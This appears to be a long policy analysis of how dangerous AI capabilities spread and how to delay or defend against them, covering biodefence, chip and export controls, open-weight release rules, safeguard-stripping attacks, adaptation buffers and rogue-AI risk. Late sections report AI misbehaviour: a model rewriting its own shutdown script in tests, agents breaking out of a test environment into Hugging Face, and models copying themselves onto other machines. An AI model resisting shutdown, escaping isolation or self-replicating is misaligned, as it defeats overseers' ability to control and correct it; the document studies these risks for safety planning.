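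Respirators are the simplest form of protection. Under the American standard, an N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of test particles, but N95s did not outperform ordinary medical masks in the ResPECT trial of American health workers, published in 2019. Influenza infected 8.2% of those assigned N95s and 7.2% of those assigned medical masks, a difference that chance could explain. Participants wore their masks or respirators only near patients, so they could catch influenza elsewhere. Reusable respirators with tighter seals would suit a severe epidemic better. Supplying one to each of 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million at an assumed $30 each, but the respirators would have to be in storage before the outbreak.

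Cleaning indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light remove it. Raising that rate from two air changes an hour to the equivalent of six cuts the amount of virus by two-thirds, though people standing close together benefit less. In 2022, British and American researchers used far-UVC ultraviolet light to remove about 98% of airborne test bacteria from a room-sized chamber. There is much less evidence that such systems prevent infections in ordinary buildings. Installation is also slow. If owners fitted them in 5% of buildings a year, half would have them after ten years, while open-weight models have been catching up with leading models in months.

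Vaccines have the best measured record. The first covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in its main trial, and Britain authorised it less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The American government spent more than $10 billion to speed up covid vaccines. CEPI, an international coalition, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Even that is too slow for an uncontrolled epidemic that doubles every five days, because cases would double 20 times in 100 days, a millionfold increase. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 50 days, cases would only quadruple before the vaccine arrived. Faster vaccines therefore do more good when combined with measures that slow the spread, such as cleaner air.

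### Whether attackers keep the advantage

Attackers may have a lasting advantage because they can choose the time, the place and the disease, while defenders have to protect everyone against diseases they may not have foreseen. A vaccine made for one pathogen may do nothing against the next. One success in many attempts could be enough for an attacker, and the cost of defence falls on billions of people who see no benefit in most years. These are good reasons for Pilz and colleagues' doubt about biotechnology, and AI could strengthen them if design tools made new pathogens easier to create.

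AI also helps defenders. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much discussion as the threat. AI could speed up vaccine design, for example, but design took little of the eleven months needed for a covid-19 vaccine. Most of that time went to trials, manufacturing and distribution, which software can't shorten as easily.

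The attacker's advantage is smaller against defences that don't depend on identifying the pathogen. Filters and respirators work on airborne particles whatever their origin, so an attacker can't easily get around them by choosing a different virus, though diseases that spread by touch, food or insects would avoid them. The attacker also has to succeed at every step, and defenders can work on several steps at once. Because the steps multiply, halving each of m, t and s would reduce the hazard to an eighth.

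Defenders have not yet made those cuts. Near-universal screening could come within a few years if legislators require it, but clean air in most buildings would probably take more than a decade. Until then, a hazard floor from biology would depend heavily on how quickly better models raise novices' completion rate well above 5%, and on how much models already help people with relevant experience.

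## Proposals to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading

Patching, DNA screening and clean air all limit the harm people can do with a capability after it has spread. Nonproliferation is a policy of preventing most people from getting the capability, indefinitely. Governments have done this with nuclear weapons for decades with considerable success, so some researchers want to treat dangerous AI models similarly.

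### The nonproliferation programme

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out a detailed proposal. They expect powerful states to deter one another from reckless AI projects. They consider terrorists and small pariah states too unpredictable to deter, so they propose three ways to limit what these groups can do.

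The first proposal is to regulate advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, so its built-in software could shut it down if it were in the wrong country. The chip could also need regular permission from its supplier to keep running.

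The second proposal is to protect model weights from theft by vetting staff and limiting who can reach the files. Hendrycks and his co-authors want security good enough to stop terrorist groups and disloyal employees. They think keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. In their view, publishing dangerous weights may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, so they propose an international ban on releasing any model as capable as an expert virologist.

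The third proposal is to build safeguards into models that the public can use. These include refusal training, filters, government stress tests and identity checks, which would let a real virologist get help that an anonymous customer could not. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

### Toner's objection

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that widely available AI could let terrorists cause a catastrophe. But she thinks supporters of this programme misunderstand what they have to control. A policy with a frontier target applies to the most capable models of the day, which only a few huge computing clusters can train. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to one ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Terrorists only need a model that is good enough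 for their attack, so preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target.

Training a model to a fixed capability takes less computation every year, so regulators have more and more places to watch. The table shows this for a capability that first took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It uses Ho's best guess that the computation needed falls tenfold a year, and assumes each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

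| Years after first training | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 290 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 29 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 3 |

Inspectors could probably find a site with 29,000 chips, but not every group with three. At the slow end of Ho's range, where the number of chips required halves each year, the run would still need about 1,800 after four years. The strength of Toner's objection therefore depends on how fast that number falls, which researchers know only roughly.

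Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Officials could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She sees some value in the individual measures. Chip controls could limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and location checks might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She also favours delaying open releases if defenders use the time well. She reports that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two, but Hendrycks and his co-authors explicitly want to stop the spread permanently.

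### The cost of control

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry about what governments would have to do to enforce such a policy. They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. A ban on open-weight models would have at least the first two.

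Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Governments could enforce it, at great expense, because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. They expect that a government determined to keep a capability scarce would restrict chips first, then open-weight models, and then paid access and published research. A single cheaper training method could also defeat the policy.

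Chips come closest to being a bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. The essay concludes that controls can delay a technology's spread but can't prevent it.

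Kapoor and Narayanan also recall how the American government tried to restrict encryption software. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and officials eventually abandoned the restrictions. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The episode is good evidence that software is hard to contain, but weaker evidence that governments should let any dangerous software spread, because encryption mainly protects people.

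### A reply from the nonproliferation side

Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that Toner's cost curve applies to people who train their own models, while almost all would-be attackers download models that a few companies have published. If governments could persuade or force those companies to keep the most dangerous weights private, they would not need to watch everyone with three chips. That would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's preventive policing.

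Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking after about four to seven months. The delay could be longer if nobody published weights. A group with $1 million that wanted a $100 million capability would then have to wait for training costs to fall a hundredfold. That would take about 1.8 years at the faster estimated rate of decline (13-fold a year) and 3.4 years at the slower one (3.9-fold a year). The wait could be longer still, because some of the past savings came from copying published models, but theft of the weights could end it at any time.

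A delay can also lower the hazard floor permanently if it applies to every new capability. Suppose newly spread capabilities add 0.02 percentage points to the floor each year, so that it reaches 0.2% after ten years. If each capability took two years longer to spread, the floor would be 0.16% by then and would stay 0.04 points lower than without the delay. It would still rise unless defences improved.

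Hendrycks and colleagues accept that control would be imperfect, and they expect location checks only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They also argue that rivals can cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States did when it helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in the former Soviet Union. Their case is strongest for biology, where one release could do enormous harm. These arguments largely answer the objection that nonproliferation must lead to a police state, but they support a delay of some years much better than an indefinite one.

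### How five instruments compare

The five main instruments act on different routes by which a capability spreads.

| Instrument | Route it closes | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds and export controls | Training a similar model | Cheaper training, smuggling, chips from other makers |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | Renting chips to train or run a model | Models that fit on hardware people own |
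| Tiered rules for open release | Downloading the model | A release by any developer outside the rules |
| Filtering of training data | Getting dangerous knowledge from a downloaded model | Retraining, or supplying the missing knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | Stripping safeguards from a downloaded model | A new method of attack |

**Compute thresholds.** A compute threshold applies extra rules to any training run above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. In the earlier table, the compute needed for the capability falls to that level after one year, so models that reproduce it later escape the rules. Regulators could lower the threshold tenfold every year to keep up, but the rules would soon cover large numbers of harmless models.

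Export controls have made chips scarcer in China, though nobody knows how much further behind this has put Chinese open-weight models. The controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware. Toner points out that controls on advanced chips also don't stop someone from running a downloaded model on eight ordinary graphics cards in a basement.

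**Identity checks for cloud customers.** Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models have to rent servers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who train powerful models. These checks would make anonymous use harder, but there is little direct evidence of how much misuse they would prevent. Attackers can use stolen accounts, as some did in the autumn of 2026, or rent from a company in another country. Cloud companies also can't easily tell what a customer is running without inspecting the customer's private work.

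The protection lasts until a model of similar ability fits on a computer that people can buy. On general tests, this has taken six to twelve months, but it may take longer for the newest hacking models, which are much larger.

**Tiered rules for open release.** *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when they can show that release is safe enough. A developer would test each model against specific threats, and a model that failed would stay closed or go only to selected users. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long.

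Companies already make such decisions, but inconsistently. *Beyond the binary*, published online by the Centre for Future Generations, contrasts Anthropic's Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not measure weapons-related skills, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous.

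DeepSeek adopted its own release rules on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for the company's online service now needs separate approval before the company can publish the weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. An evaluation that the safety organisation Concordia AI published about a week before the rules were adopted illustrates the difference between hosted and downloadable models. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

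**Filtering of training data.** A developer can remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, without harming their other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted much better than models with other safeguards.

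That is among the best results for any open-weight safeguard, but the attack needed little computing. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, one chip like those in the earlier table would finish it in about nine hours. Collecting the right text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

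Filtering should be less effective against hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge. Models can also get better at hacking through practice, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did, and practice requires no dangerous text.

**Tamper-resistant training.** Developers can also try to make safeguards hard to remove. In 2024 a team that included Hendrycks introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. It repeatedly retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much dangerous ability comes back, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. In simplified form, the developer minimises

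dangerous ability after simulated attacks + c × loss of ordinary ability

where c sets how much ordinary ability matters. The team reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, other researchers defeated them with small changes to the way they retrained the model.

A developer has to anticipate attacks before publishing a model, while attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as the model is useful. Even a few weeks of protection could help defenders prepare, but developers can't count on protection lasting for years.

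### American controls in 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers would voluntarily give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

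Pre-release access can reveal a danger early, but it does not stop another developer from publishing a similar model later. Such access is also hard to judge from outside. Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the government had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. He describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice, despite its voluntary form.

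The government acted much more forcefully on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Joe Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone until 1 July.

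The order shows that a government can withdraw a closed model almost at once. But that power is crude without identity checks, since defenders and American customers also lost access. The order had no effect on open-weight models that people had already downloaded. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix (2026) presented the episode as evidence that the United States needed a more stable system of rules.

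American law has generally treated published weights more leniently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this arrangement, but an essay on the legal site Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. The Trump administration moved to scrap the rule that May.

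In 2026 American officials considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, partly in response to claims that Chinese companies had distilled American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to oppose broad restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and computing power to people who run such models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

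Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that open-weight developers should have the same duty as others to reduce risk. Jack Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### European duties and Chinese permission

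The EU's AI Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model is in this class. They must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

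The Act doesn't forbid publication. As Özcan and colleagues explain, its voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor a model after people download it, and encourages them to focus on safeguards and documentation before release.

China's choices matter more at present, because its companies make the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register before exporting them. The ministry said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that terrorists or other non-state groups could use some of these technologies to threaten everyone's security. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws. The controls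 would not cover technology that is already public.

However, the ministry also promised nearly automatic approval for companies that want to publish AI technology openly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft also exempts access through an online interface, which the American order against Anthropic had restricted. The draft's effect will depend largely on whether officials treat a general-purpose model that writes exploits as a banned hacking technology.

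Early signs suggest they won't. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within days, according to a state-affiliated social media account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the draft appeared. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) then presented the release as part of a national success.

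Webster says Beijing has let Chinese companies publish open-weight models because they put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, attract investors and undercut expensive American products. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end this, because the state already watches the internet closely, but cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. In July President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. It has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing the models.

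### One permissive developer

A capability becomes public when the first developer publishes it, however long the others hold back. If developer i would publish after Tᵢ months, the public waits

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

T depends only on the least cautious developer in the world, because a model published in one country is available in all of them. Making other developers more cautious therefore does not change T.

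The least cautious developer may be mistaken rather than malicious. Suppose a release would be too dangerous, and each developer independently has a small chance of wrongly judging it safe. The table shows the chance that at least one developer publishes.

| Number of capable developers | Each errs 10% of the time | Each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
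| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It gets worse as training becomes cheaper and more companies develop such models. Shared tests could reduce it, since developers who saw the same evidence would disagree less often, though a flawed test could then mislead all of them. One careless release can also loosen the rules at companies that, like DeepSeek, judge a new model against those already available.

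An agreement needs to cover only the countries and companies that could publish a dangerous model soon. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, the lag would depend on the next-best developer willing to publish, perhaps in the United States or France. If that developer were a year behind them, a five-month lag would become 17 months. Someone would then have to persuade that developer to stop as well.

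## Adaptation buffers: using the delay to build defences

If a dangerous capability will eventually spread, the value of delaying it depends mostly on what people do in the meantime. Toner, who doubts that governments can stop the spread for good, calls this time an adaptation buffer, which people can use to build defences. It starts when people learn that the capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available.

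A buffer can be much longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models, which AISI estimated in July 2026 at four to seven months for hacking. The buffer starts as soon as someone can clearly forecast a capability, which can be well before a closed model has it and the lag begins. If researchers forecast a capability 18 months before any closed model has it, and open-weight models follow six months after the first closed model, the buffer is two years.

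Toner therefore suggests lengthening buffers from both ends. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting, for example by running trials of how much AI helps people make biological weapons. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. The weak results of the later laboratory trial with novices suggest this warning may have come early. An early warning does little harm if people respond by storing respirators, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

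Her other suggestions include training the operators of power grids and water systems, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

### Adapting society to a capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic way to look for such measures. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Similarly, a sea wall is an adaptation to climate change because it limits flood damage without cutting emissions.

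They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Refusal training and access controls act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the last three stages. One of their worked examples is a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

| Stage | What happens | How society can adapt |
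|---|---|---|
| Use | A terrorist group uses AI to attack essential services | Avoidance: agreements to trace and prosecute attackers across borders; better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The attack shuts down or damages a power grid | Defence: AI that finds and repairs flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Wider damage | People die, the economy suffers, and states may come into conflict | Remedy: backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

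Remedies are easy to overlook in a debate about who has which model. A hospital with its own generators can keep patients alive through a blackout even if nobody knows how the attackers got in. Small improvements at each stage also compound. If avoidance, defence and remedy each removed a fifth of the risk left by the stage before, about half of the original risk would remain (0.8³ = 51%).

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. The last step can be very slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

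### What a buffer buys

The defence half-life is the time that defences need to halve the hazard from one fixed capability. Suppose a capability would add 0.4% a year to the hazard if it spread through an undefended world, and the defence half-life, T, is two years. People start building defences as soon as they recognise the danger, and the capability spreads after a buffer of B years. Its hazard t years after recognition is then

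h(t) = 0.4% × 2^(−t/T) for t ≥ B

and zero before that. Over the whole future this adds up to

total hazard = 0.4% × (T / ln 2) × 2^(−B/T)

The total is 1.15% with no buffer, 0.97% with a six-month buffer, and 0.58% with a two-year buffer. The two-year buffer halves the total because it lasts one half-life, but the six-month buffer removes only 16% of it.

All of these numbers are invented, and the half-life matters most. The table shows the total hazard from one capability for three half-lives.

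| Defence half-life | No buffer | Six-month buffer | Two-year buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.29% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 2 years | 1.15% | 0.97% | 0.58% |
| 10 years | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Extending the buffer from six months to two years removes seven-eighths of the hazard in the top row but only a tenth in the bottom row. Extra time therefore cuts the hazard by a larger proportion where defences are already quick. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks with Claude Mythos Preview might have been enough for companies that control important software, but that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer. For these slower defences, an extra year and a half changes little unless the work speeds up.

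### A new danger every year

In this model the hazard from each capability fades towards zero, so a single capability can't produce a permanent floor. But Mythos Preview is unlikely to be the last dangerous model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that as companies train models for biological research, they will probably also become better at helping people design weapons.

Suppose that an equally dangerous capability arrives every year and needs its own defences. Once the older capabilities have built up, the average annual hazard equals the total from one capability multiplied by n, the number that arrive each year:

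floor = n × 0.4% × (T / ln 2) × 2^(−B/T)

With one arrival a year, the floor is 0.97% a year for a six-month buffer and 0.58% a year for a two-year buffer. These are the same figures as before, but society now runs that risk every year instead of once. At 0.97% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 62%.

The hazard rises each time a new capability spreads, then falls until the next one spreads. With a six-month buffer, it ranges from 0.81% to 1.15%. About half of it always comes from capabilities that spread within the past two years. Defenders could succeed against every danger they had faced and still see no improvement in the total, because new capabilities keep adding to it.

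A renewal floor falls only if buffers lengthen, defences speed up, new dangers arrive less often, or one defence covers several dangers. The table shows the six-month buffer case with each of these changes.

| Change | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97% |
| Two-year buffer | 0.58% |
| Defence half-life of one year | 0.41% |
| A new capability every two years | 0.49% |
| All three of these changes | 0.07% |
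| Each defence covers four successive capabilities | 0.62% |

Shared defences help because work on them has already begun when later capabilities arrive. If one set of defences worked against every future capability, the hazard would rise for the first two or three years and then fall towards zero. No real defence is that general, but some are broader than others. Clean indoor air protects against many airborne diseases, and a hospital's generators work whatever caused the blackout.

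A renewal floor lasts only while someone keeps introducing new dangerous capabilities. If everyone stopped, the capabilities already on their way would still spread, but after that the hazard would halve every two years.

### Defences that start late or stall

The model's most doubtful assumption is that defences begin when people recognise the danger. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) warns against expecting this to happen by default, and compares a wasted buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed.

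Starting late also raises the hazard in the model. If people begin work a year after they recognise the danger, a two-year buffer leaves a total hazard of 0.82% per capability instead of 0.58%. With the same delay, a six-month buffer leaves 1.35%, which is worse than having no buffer and starting at once.

Developers could avoid wasting a buffer by making its end depend on progress on defences. Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be too dangerous to release in one society and acceptable in a more resilient one. In the example, a developer who waited until the hazard had fallen from 0.4% to 0.1% a year would have to wait four years, far longer than Z.ai's two-week delay. The wait would achieve little if another developer published a similar model sooner.

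The next assumption is that defences keep improving. Governments can cut them instead, and Humpal, Noyes and Valentine (2026), in *Resilience Without Capacity*, accuse the United States of adopting a cyber strategy that depends on capabilities the government is cutting. Defences may also reach a limit. If they never remove the last 5% of each capability's hazard, every new capability permanently adds 0.02 percentage points to the total yearly hazard. After 50 years these additions total one percentage point, about as much as the original floor.

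Dangers can also arrive faster than defenders can deal with them. If twice as many arrived each year and the same people had to handle them all, the defence half-life might also double. The floor would then rise more than fourfold, to 4.2% a year. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats come at once, along with economic and political upheaval.

Sometimes there may be no buffer. Toner mentions that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also warns that improvements made outside a model can give more people access to advanced capabilities, and recommends building resilience because other forms of governance may not be ready in time.

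The model probably overestimates the floor because it adds the hazards from all capabilities together, while the same attackers may switch to the newest tool. If only the most recently spread capability mattered, the floor with a six-month buffer would be 0.28% a year instead of 0.97%. The true floor is probably between these two figures, because an attack on a power grid and an engineered disease need different people and different defences.

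### Stronger models as protection against weaker ones

The owners of the strongest closed models can use their lead to find software flaws, as in Project Glasswing, or to design medicines. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to use this lead for defence.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the idea to AI takeover. He writes that closed models have been about six months ahead of open-weight ones for several years and will probably stay ahead. If the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably act as people intend, they could give people six months to prepare for a dangerous open-weight model. Defenders would still have the stronger models after its release.

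Alexander concludes that open-weight models would pose a limited threat of takeover if the big companies aligned their own models, but he says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

He finds human misuse more troubling but expects governments to respond after the first serious incident. He expects a small attack to come first and cause a political panic, because AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He also notes that in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism, the median attack by a non-state group killed no one.

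This reasoning works only if a warning attack happens in time. Suppose AI takes two years to go from doubling the deadliness of attacks to multiplying it a thousandfold. If people attempt one attack every ten years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in those two years is 18%. If AI raises the rate to one a year, the chance is 86%. Alexander acknowledges the problem but thinks that attempts will become more frequent, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention.

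Even if the warning comes, a ban would not affect models that people have already downloaded, and many defences would start after the buffer had ended. Alexander accepts this because he thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up political influence that safety advocates need elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument against campaigning for a ban, but it doesn't apply to vaccines or better hospital security, which don't require one.

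Toner thinks stronger models can partly protect against weaker ones in some cases, and she treats this as one part of using a buffer well. It should work best when a model can do most of the defensive work itself.

### Why defences spread slowly

Ee and Kraprayoon describe a large gap between Project Glasswing's launch partners and what they call "trailing-edge organisations", such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organisations run essential services on old systems and can't outbid banks for security staff. Many poorly defended targets used to escape attention because skilled attackers were scarce, but cheap AI attacks could quickly change that.

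Access to a strong model does not by itself make such an organisation safe. A hospital also needs people who can supervise the model and integrate it without interrupting care. Caution is sensible, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

Slow adoption can cancel the benefit of an excellent defence. Suppose a tool protects a hospital completely, but only a tenth of the remaining unprotected hospitals adopt it each year. The defence half-life is then 6.6 years, and with a six-month buffer the renewal floor would be 3.6% a year instead of 0.97%.

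Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to run a programme like Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated covid vaccines in the United States. Officials would first decide which defenders need help most, based on how many people each one serves and how long its service would take to restore. Companies and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools that a water utility can use, and engineers would install them on site. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, already runs a small version of this. It is spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically find and repair flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test them.

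Cost could be another obstacle. In 2025 Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security argued that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for all of their systems, while attackers need it for only a few targets, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026). Suppose a country has 10,000 important systems and a thorough check costs $1,000 per system, or $10 million in total. If defenders check 90% of them, an attacker with $50,000 can check 50 at random and has a 99.5% chance of reaching at least one that defenders haven't checked. That system may still be secure, but it is more likely than the others to have a flaw the attacker can use.

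Restricting models can also take money and attention away from defence, as Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues. As a rough guide, lengthening the buffer from six months to two years lowers the floor in the model from 0.97% to 0.58%. But the whole gain would disappear if paying for the restrictions slowed defensive work enough to raise its half-life from two years to 2.8.

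The think tank CEPA adds that restrictions may leave defenders worse off than attackers and cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against intruders. This is a good reason to give defenders wide access, but not a reason to let attackers have the newest models on the same day.

### When nobody controls the model

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

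Open-weight models make this risk harder to manage because anyone who downloads one could give it a goal and leave it running unsupervised. This could cause harm even if nobody intended it, so Sotos's count of people who would deliberately end civilisation may leave out much of the danger.

Researchers pay particular attention to whether a model can copy itself to other machines, because switching off one computer would not stop a model that had done so. Black, Stickland and colleagues earlier tested five leading models and found that they posed no credible threat of this kind but were improving rapidly. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) reported that open-weight models had copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable test machines, and that their success rates were rising alongside those of closed models.

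Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) says that small models might be only months from spreading across cheap household devices. GLM-5.2 could already complete the whole process of copying itself in simplified tests. Smaller models managed many of the separate steps, and the researchers expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. His criticism is fair, because the tests show that some models can copy themselves under easy conditions, but not that they would do so unprompted or get past ordinary security.

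Copying also need not lead to catastrophe, since a weak model that spread widely might be no worse than a hard-to-remove computer virus. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, points out that AI systems have already broken into other computers and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape remains hypothetical.

If a dangerous model did escape, however, the half-life model would no longer describe the hazard well. If the copies doubled every week, one copy would become about a thousand in ten weeks, while defences with a two-year half-life would reduce the danger from each copy by only 6%. Growth would slow once the model ran out of insecure machines, so securing those machines beforehand would be the most useful defence.

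Alexander's stronger closed models could help with that work and with finding escaped copies, provided that their developers had them under control. The break-in at Hugging Face, Sourbut's main example, is a reason to doubt that they would. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test. A company can shut down its own agents, unlike a model that others have downloaded, but only after it notices a problem.

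Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be "almost impossible" to reverse, whether people run it or it acts on its own. Even shutting down the global internet might not stop a capable model that could copy itself and adapt. He therefore wants governments to prepare to stop companies from training such models, since a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few.

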